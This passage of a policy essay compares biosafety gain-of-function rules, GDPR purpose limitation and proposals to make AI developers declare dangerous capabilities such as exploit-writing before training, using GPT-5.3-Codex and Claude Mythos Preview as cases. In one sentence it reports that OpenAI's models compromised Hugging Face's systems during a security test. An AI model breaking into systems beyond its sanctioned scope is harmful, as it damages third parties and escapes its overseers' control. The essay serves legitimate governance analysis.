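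The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects mostly to the definitions. ASM (2026) called the line between banned and "potential" research ambiguous, and complained that the definitions are broad while the penalty for violations is high. A scientist who cannot tell whether an experiment is legal to fund, and whose wrong guess could cost the university five years of grants, will probably choose another experiment. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

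Some critics doubt that a new body was needed. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), the consultant Brenna Doran argued that existing safeguards already support safe science and asked which gap another committee would fill. The auditors' 2023 findings are a fairly good answer. Agencies were deciding for themselves what to refer, without a clear standard, and almost nothing reached the reviewers.

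The government also defended the policy this way. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says on its web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several complex and subjective ones with a "single, clear standard". It also says the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not affect the development of essential medicines.

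Bhattacharya has a point about independence, even though the agencies keep the final decision. The claim of clarity is much harder to accept. Whether a project is banned depends on whether it "could" have significant negative consequences, and the policy's examples of these range from a surge in hospital admissions that disrupts the health system to trade losses in an agricultural commodity. The policy defines "have the potential" to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. But the difference between a potential for an outcome and a "substantial risk" of one is left to judgement, so the tuberculosis laboratory can't tell from the policy where one ends and the other begins.

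The agencies' guidance could fix some of this, but NIH's pauses in 2025 are a bad sign, because officials using a similar definition stopped antibody studies that did not use pathogens directly.

The older rules were clearer because they relied partly on a list. Under the 2012 policy, a scientist could quickly check whether an agent was among the 15 listed. But a dangerous pathogen may not be on a list, and a newly engineered one almost certainly won't be. The 2026 policy deliberately replaces the list with a definition based on risk, which can apply to any pathogen but makes it less clear what is covered. AI companies face the same choice. Anthropic's table of thresholds works like the old list, while OpenAI's tests for adding a capability are more like the new definition.

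The policy could also turn out too lax, as Lipsitch fears. The researcher makes the first judgement and has an incentive to judge the work harmless. The agency is supposed to catch mistakes, but its only evidence is the proposal. Even if the review body audited as many negative attestations as it is allowed to, three-quarters would go unchecked each year.

Gronvall raised a more basic problem, which 虎嗅网 also reports. Researchers run experiments because they cannot always predict the results. AI developers make the same objection about training. The policy's drafters dealt with this by asking researchers to forecast the results at the start and to stop if the forecast proves wrong. That seems reasonable for an experiment that someone can stop in an afternoon by closing an incubator. But the policy also allows penalties for failing to recognise an unexpected danger, which is harsh if the danger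 was hard to see.

### Applying the categories to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed in 2023 that governments and companies treat research on large language models as dual-use research of concern, the term US policy then used for biological research of this kind. They rewrote each of NSABB's seven categories for AI.

Some of the categories adapt well to AI. The first, making a biological agent more harmful, becomes making malicious activities such as cyberattacks more effective. The fourth, helping a biological agent spread, becomes helping attackers disguise malicious code so that security systems miss it. A model trained to write exploits would fit the first category and might fit the fourth, and a tester could measure both capabilities.

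Grinbaum and Adomaitis also point out that the airborne H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature, which is a good reply to the objection that pathogens are natural and models are not. Scientists made these viruses on purpose, to learn something, and making them created the risk. In that respect, a virologist who selects for transmissibility is in a similar position to an engineer who rewards successful exploits.

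Other categories translate to AI less well. In biology, changing the "host range" means changing which species a pathogen can infect. In the AI version, it means that models are cheap enough for more people to misuse, so the category describes potential attackers instead of potential victims. "Enhancing the susceptibility of a host population" becomes society's growing reliance on language models. That may be a serious problem, but it comes from millions of people choosing to use them, and no reviewer could find it in the plan for a particular training run. The category on immunity becomes the failure of watermarks and fact-checking tools to keep up with generated text, which is a problem of the whole industry.

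As a result, the rewritten categories do not separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on language models in general qualifies. In biology, the categories were useful because most experiments fell outside them, and for years the list of 15 agents narrowed the field further. Reviewers who had to examine every language model could not give extra time to the dangerous ones, such as a model that writes exploits.

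They also acknowledge that the older dual-use guidelines made little lasting difference to science. The guidelines, they write, asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen kinds of damage, which suited lawyers better than biologists. They concede that experts could not agree on the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research and that people can manipulate the analysis. They expect the benefits of language models to be especially hard to quantify. Dual-use rules have also worked mostly through government grants, which the big AI developers do not depend on.

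Developers do not design generative models for a specific purpose, and this is the concession that matters most for a justification of need. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who admitted to building a business around a technology that nobody had developed to solve a particular problem. A reviewer cannot weigh the benefit of something with no stated aim. But this difficulty applies more to a whole model than to a capability that its developer deliberately trains for.

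Grinbaum and Adomaitis borrowed the part of pathogen review in which reviewers identify dangerous research, but not the part in which they decide whether it is needed. Their recommendations include testing models for abuse, using better training data, marking machine-written text and dividing responsibility between developers and users. None would require developers to look for a safer alternative, as P3CO's fourth criterion required virologists to do.

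They also said that putting language models in these categories would not mean prohibiting them, noting that gain-of-function research was still going on. That was a fair description of US policy in 2023. Since July 2026, however, the US government has refused to fund research in almost the same seven categories. A legislator who applied them to AI today would have to decide whether to require a review of models that fit a category or to ban them.

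## How data protection law ties data and models to a stated purpose

European data protection law mostly relies on stated purposes instead of reviewing or banning activities. An organisation can usually collect personal data (information about an identifiable person) without anyone's permission. But it has to say what the data is for, and it may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose, a rule called purpose limitation. Two German scholars want to extend this rule to trained AI models, so that a developer would have to state a model's purpose before training and later users would have to keep to it.

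The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" (Article 5(1)(b)). They may later use the data for a different purpose if it is compatible with the original one.

### Stating the purpose

*Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the EU regulators in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, explains what "specified", "explicit" and "legitimate" mean. It interprets the directive that came before the GDPR, but the wording of the principle has hardly changed.

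An organisation must specify its purpose by the time it collects the data, in enough detail to show which uses the purpose includes and excludes. The Working Party said that "marketing purposes", "future research" and "IT-security purposes" would usually be too vague on their own. By the same standard, "for cyber defence" would probably be too vague a justification for developing an exploit-writing model.

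A purpose is explicit if the organisation has expressed it clearly enough for its staff, the regulator and the people whose data it uses to understand it in the same way. This rules out hidden purposes. In one of the Working Party's examples, an employer breathalyses its drivers and tells them, truthfully, that the law requires it to check for alcohol, but also secretly uses the machine's records to catch drivers who arrive late.

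A "legitimate" purpose has to comply with the law in general, including discrimination law, and the Working Party also looked at what people could reasonably expect. But the organisation does not have to show that its purpose is important.

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and every ground except consent requires the use to be necessary for something, such as carrying out a contract or saving a life. A company that relies on its own "legitimate interests" must also check that the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses do not outweigh its own. The GDPR therefore contains a mild version of the three parts of a justification of need: a stated purpose, a necessity test and a weighing of interests. The organisation normally does all of this itself, but it must be able to show a regulator that it complied.

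### Changing the purpose

An organisation that wants to use data for a new purpose can ask people for consent, or rely on a necessary and proportionate law that permits the new use. Otherwise, it has to decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, which closely follow a list that the Working Party recommended to legislators in 2013.

Two of the Working Party's examples show how the factors apply. In the first, a car manufacturer discovers a defect that could cause serious accidents, and the national vehicle registry gives the manufacturer the owners' names and addresses so that it can recall the cars. In the second, a doctor gives his wife, who runs a travel agency, the details of patients who have just left hospital. She sends them offers for "Get Well Quick" holidays.

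| Factor in Article 6(4) | Recalling the cars | Selling the holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Fairly close, because both concern who owns a particular car | Weak, because a holiday is not part of the patient's treatment |
| Context of collection | Owners might expect this use and would hardly object to it | Patients expect their doctor to keep their details confidential |
| Nature of the data | Car ownership, which is not very sensitive | Health information, which has special legal protection |
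| Consequences for people | Fewer accidents | Sales offers aimed at people in a vulnerable state |
| Safeguards | A contract that forbids other uses, such as marketing, and security measures | None mentioned |

The Working Party concluded that the recall was probably compatible and the holiday offers probably were not. It had some doubts even about the recall, because the manufacturer might misuse the owners' details or fail to protect them. No single factor determines whether a use is compatible, and the Working Party warned against applying the list mechanically.

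It also faulted the doctor because his wife could have advertised less intrusively, for example by leaving brochures in his waiting room. Similarly, it said that a supermarket that searched its loyalty-card records for customers who bought a lot of alcohol or fatty food, and posted them health leaflets, could have put the leaflets near the tills instead. Article 6(4) does not mention alternatives, but its list is open-ended, so the assessment can include a necessity test.

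This version of the test is stricter in one respect than the one in the 2017 pathogen framework, which counted a safer method as an alternative only if it was equally effective. The Working Party counted brochures in a waiting room as an alternative to sending personal letters to people who had just been ill, even though the brochures would presumably sell fewer holidays.

Article 5(1)(b) treats later use of personal data for scientific research, statistics or public archives as compatible with the original purpose, provided the organisation puts suitable safeguards in place. A hospital that collected voice recordings to treat patients might be able to use them in a study without showing that the two purposes are closely linked.

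### How a vague purpose weakens the other duties

Article 5(1)(c) also limits personal data to what is necessary for the stated purpose, and Article 5(1)(e) generally forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires.

Suppose the employer with the breathalyser states that its purpose is to stop drunk drivers from starting a shift. It needs to know whether each driver passed the test that day, but not who was late, and it has little reason to keep a clean result for years. If it had written "staff management", arrival times would become relevant, and the personnel department could argue for keeping every result for as long as the driver worked there. The employer could collect far more and still say it held only what was necessary. This is why the Working Party treated a specific purpose as a precondition for the other duties.

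Regulators and courts have applied these limits to large data users. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says it is disproportionate to add a lot of personal data to a training set for only a slight improvement in performance. In an Austrian user's case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how long a social network may keep data for targeted advertising, and called unlimited storage for that purpose "a disproportionate interference" in users' rights, as quoted in the National Law Review. Advertising is a fairly clear purpose, so stating a purpose does not by itself justify keeping everything.

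The same reasoning could apply to a dangerous capability. If a developer says its model will help hospitals fix known types of software flaw, a reviewer can ask whether the model needs to write working exploits, and for which systems. A purpose as broad as "security" might justify almost any offensive skill. A justification based on a temporary advantage for defenders, such as the one OpenAI describes, should presumably also expire when that advantage ends. The developer would then have to make a new case for keeping the model.

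### Binding the model as well as the data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so an organisation can escape purpose limitation by making its data anonymous. The philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that this leaves a serious gap for AI. Their paper appeared in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* in 2025, after a January 2024 preprint.

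They illustrate the gap with a research group at a university hospital. Psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings and medical records to help improve diagnosis. The researchers anonymise the data and train a model that can detect depression from a person's voice. They train it so that nobody can recover information about an individual patient from its weights.

The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on recordings from its telephone hotline to estimate which applicants are depressed. The GDPR does not restrict the sale, because the model contains no personal data. The regulation applies when the insurer analyses an applicant's voice, but the insurer can ask for consent, and an applicant who refuses may not get a policy. The insurer might also build the model into a larger system for scoring risk, so that no diagnosis appears in its files.

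Anonymisation protects the patients fairly well in this case. The people at risk are the insurance applicants, who never gave the hospital any data. By volunteering, the patients affected what an insurer could find out about everyone else. In *AI models*, heise online's interview with both scholars, Ruschemeier says that no individual can make a decision that big.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules, which their project's website states roughly as follows:

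- **For models:** people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected its training data.
- **For training data:** people may train a model on a dataset only if the purpose of the model is compatible with the purposes for which someone originally collected the data.

The first rule would stop the hospital from selling its model to the insurer. The second covers a simpler workaround, in which the hospital gives the insurer the anonymised recordings to train its own model. The preprint points out that UK Biobank, which holds health data from volunteers, had shared anonymised datasets with insurers.

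Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's second rule, which covers training data, has a weakness because it depends on compatibility. They themselves criticise the GDPR's compatibility factors as rather insubstantial and arbitrary, partly because companies apply the factors to themselves. The preprint's definition is stricter and requires the training and use of the model to follow the original purposes, although other passages in the preprint also mention compatible purposes.

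### From tracing the data to permission for release

The preprint describes a procedure that becomes more demanding as the risk increases. Anyone who trains a model must first find out where the data came from and why someone collected it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this "backward accountability". It applies to anonymised data too, so an insurer that bought the hospital's recordings could not plead ignorance of how the hospital got them.

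Before training, the developer must also assess what else people could do with the model, including uses the developer does not intend. The hospital would have to consider how insurers and employers might use the model, even if it planned to work only with doctors.

If the assessment finds a high-risk use, the developer would have to register the model with a central authority, which would list it in a public database. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect registration to apply to exceptionally large models, powerful open-source models, models that could affect very many people, and models that could be used for purposes on the AI Act's high-risk list. The hospital's model would very likely qualify. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of a talk by the two scholars, says they were still developing criteria for this tiered system and looking at how to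 connect it to the AI Act's database.

A developer that wanted to publish the weights of a registered model would have to wait for the authority's decision. The authority could allow publication or require "hosted access", in which the developer runs the model on its own computers and lets outsiders send requests to it. If the hospital published the weights, it would also have to publish its risk assessment, and everyone who downloaded the model would have to use it only for the stated purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say their proposal would help open-source AI by making it safer to publish models. It probably would make publication safer where users obey the law, but a rule about purpose is hard to enforce against someone who has downloaded a model anonymously.

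A draft of the AI Act relied heavily on the provider's description of what a system was for. The two scholars warned that a company might invent a harmless purpose to avoid the high-risk category. They wanted a supervisory authority to decide the purpose by looking at the system's potential uses and the context in which it was developed. A reviewer of dangerous capabilities would need a similar power.

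### What the proposal would mean for dangerous capabilities

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier mainly want to control reuse and the power that comes with it. A company that owns the depression model can guess the mental health of anyone whose voice it can record. It has this power before it analyses any applicant, so they argue that the law should regulate who holds the model as well as each use of it. They add that patients who see their data used against other people will lose trust in research and stop volunteering.

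Their argument that a model can be dangerous merely by existing applies equally to a model that writes exploits. Their proposal also covers models that contain no personal data. If the developer in the running example had to assess secondary uses before training, it would quickly find that criminals could use the model to attack hospitals. It would then have to register the model and could not publish the weights without permission.

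The two definitions are much less useful here. If a developer collects flawed programs to train a model to exploit them, the data and the model have exactly the same purpose. The rule was designed for data that somebody gave for a good reason, and it does little to address data that a company created for a dangerous purpose.

A change of purpose is also not the main danger. Unlike the depression model, which becomes harmful when it moves from a clinic to an insurer, an exploit-writing model can do harm while its owner is still using it as planned. OpenAI's models did so when they compromised Hugging Face's systems during a security test. A purpose listed in a public register is also unlikely to restrain a thief who copies the weights.

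A deeper difference is who has to justify what. Ruschemeier told heise online that in a liberal society everything is allowed, and anyone who wants to ban something has to justify the ban by pointing to the risk and potential for harm. Similarly, according to the preprint, the case for regulation grows stronger as the effects on people become more serious. A requirement to justify need would reverse that burden by making the developer explain why it should be allowed to proceed. Under purpose limitation, the hospital in the example would have to state a purpose and stick to it, but would not have to show that doctors needed a machine to detect depression.

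Such a reversal seems easier to defend for a model that could shut down hospitals than for most uses of data. But purpose limitation does not justify the reversal, which needs a separate argument based on the scale of the possible harm.

### How well the rule has worked

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's version of purpose limitation "rather toothless" for several reasons. Organisations decide for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. People can consent to a new purpose, often without much choice. Medical research frequently relies on broad consent, which covers many possible studies at once. And a later use only has to be compatible with the original purpose, not identical, so the limit weakens as organisations repeatedly reuse the same data.

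Training sets make all of this worse because they mix data about huge numbers of people from many sources, and nobody can easily trace what happened to a particular record. According to the abstract of the 2025 journal version, reproduced by The Living Library, the principle is "often impossible to enforce" with powerful AI models. This argument is mostly about how the law is designed. It doesn't show how often companies break the rule, which would be hard to measure because most reuse happens in private.

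According to Data Protection Insider's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation*, the internet and television provider Digi had a technical problem in April 2018 and copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database for testing. Digi still had the copy in September 2019, when an ethical hacker broke into it and told the company. Digi reported the breach to the Hungarian regulator, which fined it for violating both purpose limitation and the limit on how long personal data may be kept.

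A Budapest court then referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling in *Case C-77/21* (2022) was more lenient about the copying itself. As Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains, purpose limitation does not prevent a company from copying customer data into a test database if the testing is compatible with the reason it collected the data. The storage rule is harder for a company in Digi's position to avoid, because a database made for testing has no obvious use once the tests are over.

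The case involved one company, one database and one extra purpose, yet the regulator learned about the copy only because a hacker found it. A regulator would find it much harder to discover that a developer had trained a model on data from an old project, or that an insurer had added somebody else's model to its scoring system. Registration would help, at least for developers who registered honestly.

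*Quo Vadis Purpose Limitation?*, a legal article about a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, says that the way EU law now expresses purpose limitation raises questions about the principle's role, and in particular about the function of compatible use.

Some lawmakers have replaced part of the case-by-case assessment with lists of new purposes that count as compatible with the original one. Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, introduced such a list in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026) reports. Under *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, an organisation that originally collected the data by consent can generally use the list only if it would be unreasonable to expect it to ask for consent again.

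The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing medical data, lists both permitted and forbidden purposes. Ruschemeier told heise online that the scheme forbids using the data for advertising or to decide on insurance or credit contracts. This would seem to cover the insurer in the depression example, but she also said it was unclear how anyone would control what happened to anonymised data afterwards, since passing it to a third party is not itself forbidden.

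She thought models would be easier to regulate than datasets, because only some organisations have the infrastructure to build models. She wanted large technology companies to train only on data whose origin they could prove. But she said OpenAI and others had already scraped almost the entire web, and she was "not particularly hopeful". Mühlhoff considered the GDPR's maximum fine of four per cent of annual turnover sensible and emphasised actually enforcing the rules.

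### Can anyone state a purpose for machine learning?

Critics often object that purpose limitation is incompatible with machine learning. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody was looking for, and people may discover the best use for a dataset years after it was collected. If researchers must state a purpose at the start, they have to either give up those discoveries or choose a purpose so broad that it limits nothing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that this has been the majority view in the scholarship on purpose limitation and big data.

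Funta and Kohlenz write in *Purpose limitation and machine learning* that the problem is especially familiar in sales. A shop that collected transaction histories and loyalty scheme records to give discounts will often want to train a model on them later. The ICO does not rule out such reuse. Its *Generative AI second call for evidence* says that developers who reuse training data for a new model must consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and that a key factor is what people reasonably expected when the processing began.

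Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their proposal restricts what people do with the trained model, so researchers can still look for unexpected patterns. The hospital's researchers might find that depressed patients pause in unusual places, or that pitch matters more than speed. They could use any of these findings to diagnose patients, and the rule would only stop them from selling the result to an insurer. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this would encourage research, because patients are more willing to share data if they know it will stay in medicine.

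This is a good reply, because researchers can state their purpose without knowing what patterns they will find. The researchers here know that they are looking for depression, even though they don't know which features of a voice will turn out to matter. Similarly, a developer that rewards a model for breaking into test computers knows what it is training the model to do, even if it has no idea which techniques the model will discover.

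A researcher writing for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, has defended purpose limitation in its existing form, concluding that it does not obstruct innovation because organisations have enough room to adapt the requirements to their own projects and risks. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, a set of data protection guidelines, tells organisations to review their processing regularly and to check that a new purpose is compatible with the original one before they adopt it. A research group can therefore change direction, so long as it first asks whether the people whose data it uses would still have agreed to take part.

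The ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* records that some financial firms that build on other companies' models feared losing the freedom to choose their own uses if developers fixed a model's purpose in advance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the insurer to lose that freedom. But the restriction would also affect a bank with a harmless use for a model, which would have to persuade someone that its use was compatible with the model's stated purpose.

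The reply is also weaker for general-purpose models. The hospital can state its model's purpose in one sentence, while the developer of a chatbot hopes that people will find uses the developer has never thought of. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, requires a sufficiently specific purpose even for developing a large language model, and naming the type of system only partly meets that requirement.

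## Can a general-purpose model's capabilities be stated in advance?

Developers can state some of a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities before they train it. They know which skills they plan to reward, and they can foresee some of the other capabilities that will result. They are much worse at predicting how strong a capability will be, and they won't foresee some capabilities at all.

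Critics of advance justification would go further, arguing that a company that trains a chatbot has no single purpose to declare, unlike the hospital with its depression model. Most of the chatbot's abilities come from broad training on text and code, and no engineer decides on each one. The company finds out what the model can do by testing it, and the testers will miss some abilities. If a regulator demands a list of capabilities before training, the company can only guess or write a list broad enough to cover anything the model might do, and it cannot explain why it needs a capability it does not know it is creating.

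AI safety researchers largely accept that tests can miss a model's capabilities. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, people often discover unexpected capabilities after a system is released, and the tests available in 2025 could not rule out a specific harmful capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the science of evaluation as "not fully mature". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its finished model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached "High" cyber capability, but treated it as "High" because it could not rule that out.

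A developer therefore cannot list all of a general-purpose model's capabilities in advance. But to justify need, it only has to declare the dangerous capabilities that it seeks or should foresee, which are a small part of the total.

### Two models that learned to hack

OpenAI knew about at least one dangerous capability in advance. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), describes the model as the first it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". OpenAI must have chosen that training, so it could have written down the purpose before it began. But the "High" level covers exploiting vulnerabilities as well as finding them, and OpenAI did not say whether it had trained the model to exploit them.

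The direct training may not have added much. OpenAI reported that the directly trained model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had no such training. For professional hacking challenges, OpenAI reported a rise from 67.4% to 77.6% in its announcement but described the two models as matched in the system card, perhaps because it scored the attempts differently. Two months earlier, OpenAI had already observed in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) that general improvements in its models carried over into specialised skills, and had advertised much stronger cybersecurity capabilities.

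Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking skills. It attributes them to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which it says also made the model better at repairing flaws.

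Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

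If Anthropic's account is right, exploit-writing was a by-product, but the company could still have foreseen it in a general way, because it was training a model to program better and was already measuring how well its models wrote exploits. The size of the jump would have been much harder to predict. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

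A sceptic with no inside information has argued that Anthropic probably did train the model on cyberattacks. The model's hacking improved much more than most of its other skills, and a spike in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill. Exploit-writing also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because there is a huge supply of free software to attack and a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic had presumably built sealed environments to test its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, and its engineers could have turned these into training tasks with little extra work.

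This is plausible, but general improvement can produce a spike too. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and the model has to get every one right. Raising its success rate at each step from 60% to 95% would raise the share of exploits it completes from less than 1% to about 60%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also reports a "striking leap" on many tests, which fits the company's account. Carlini and colleagues were in a position to know how Anthropic trained the model, so their statement should probably count for more than an inference from test scores. However, the word "explicitly" does not rule out training on related tasks, such as ones that reward a model for making a program crash.

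A rule requiring developers to declare capabilities could settle such disputes. If Anthropic had filed a list of its reinforcement learning tasks before training, a reviewer could have checked whether any of them rewarded a working exploit. If any did, Anthropic had sought the capability, and the objection from generality would not apply.

### From sudden emergence to forecasting

Capabilities that emerge as by-products are harder to state in advance, and how hard depends on how well developers can forecast them. Researchers have long been able to forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. Loss falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, along curves called scaling laws. But loss does not directly measure whether a model can write an exploit.

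In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, small models did no better than chance, and then larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called these emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which has the same effect as the ten-step exploit. With partial credit, progress often looked gradual. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity but cannot eliminate it.

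Both kinds of scoring are useful for dangerous capabilities. A hospital cares whether the exploit works, so a reviewer has to consider the all-or-nothing score. But partial credit can give a warning while that score is still close to zero.

Forecasts of particular skills have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. Modest differences in method also changed the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one research project and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two existing projects and thought better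 techniques might solve some of the problem.

Techniques have improved since then. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave a model a solution written by an expert and measured how well it predicted each next word. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the expert's steps fairly well, so this measure starts to improve before the test score does. They used the first 80,000 steps of one model's pretraining to forecast its scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps. Across ten multiple-choice tests, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power.

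A developer could try the same thing with experts' write-ups of real exploits, to see whether a partly trained model was getting close to writing its own. This may not work as well, because all the forecasts came from a single seven-billion-parameter model and its variant trained for reasoning. Patel and colleagues also did not test tasks in which a model acts on a computer over many steps, as a hacker does.

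Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pretraining. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and various statistical methods on 682 real training runs. Each had to predict the rest of a run from its first fifth. A score of 0 meant doing no better than assuming the last value would continue, and 1 meant a perfect forecast. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method reliably identified the runs that would later fail.

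In one of their smaller experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained a set of models in which a change to the code took effect only after the first fifth of the run, so the early results gave no sign of it. Two leading language models read a description of the change and correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs. This supports asking developers for their plans, because a reviewer who sees the plan for a training run may learn things that early test results cannot reveal.

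Forecasts within a single subject can be quite good. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes a formula, fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, that predicts how a 72-billion-parameter model will respond to reinforcement learning on mathematics. The evidence is discouraging for by-products, which are by definition outside the training tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues concluded that success on the training tasks did not reliably predict results elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling laws exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments.

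Forecasters can also extrapolate from the trend across the whole industry rather than from individual training runs. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six ways of doing this on 38 existing models. In February 2025, it predicted that by January 2026 models would solve 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 professional hacking challenges, or 66% with well-designed tools around the model. It cautioned that this forecast might be too low because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had come close to the maximum score, according to Epoch AI.

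The UK's AI Security Institute also underestimated how fast models' cyber capabilities were growing. In November 2025, it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

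These forecasters correctly predicted that hacking skills would improve, but they were wrong about how fast. When a forecast supports a declaration about danger, an underestimate is more serious than an overestimate, so developers should declare a ceiling they do not expect the model to exceed, rather than their best guess. Some researchers already forecast this way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper boundary of what models can reach after further training, given the computing power used to pretrain them.

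### What the French regulator accepts as a purpose

CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) rejects the objection that nobody can state a purpose for models that "may develop unanticipated characteristics". It says the requirement to state a purpose has to adapt to AI but should not disappear.

The CNIL asks the developer of a general-purpose system for two things. One is the type of system, such as a large language model or a computer vision system. The other is a list of the capabilities that the developer can reasonably foresee during development. The regulator illustrates this with purposes that it would accept and reject:

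| Stated purpose | CNIL's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large language model "able to answer questions, generate text according to context", translate, summarise and classify text | Accepted | Gives the type and the capabilities |
| A voice recognition model that can tell who is speaking and work out the person's language, age and gender | Accepted | Gives the type and the capabilities |
| "Development of a generative AI model" | Rejected | Gives no capabilities |
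| "Development and improvement of an AI system" | Rejected | Gives neither the type nor the capabilities |
| "Development of a model to identify a person's age" | Rejected | Does not give the type |

The CNIL also recommends, but does not require, that developers name the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, the functions they have excluded by design, and the conditions of use. A developer might exclude a function by building a language model that can handle only short texts, or a vision system that works too slowly to analyse live video. The developer can make the exclusions more precise after testing, when it knows more about what the system does.

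In *AI and GDPR* (2025), CNIL says it will apply the purpose requirement flexibly, so a developer that cannot define every application can instead describe the type of system and illustrate its main potential functions.

### Declarations specific enough to be wrong

The compulsory part of the CNIL's method would do little to control dangerous capabilities. Its sample answer for a large language model includes writing computer code. That describes GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos Preview, but it also describes much weaker models from years earlier, so it would not have warned a reviewer about the two newer models. The CNIL uses the stated purpose mainly to decide what personal data a developer may collect and how long the developer may keep it, and a rough description may be enough for that.

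Adding "vulnerability research" to the list would not help much. Opus 4.6 could already find flaws, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but less clearly an advance in discovering them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A developer could have written "vulnerability research" for both Anthropic models without disclosing the most dangerous difference between them, which was Mythos Preview's greater ability to exploit flaws.

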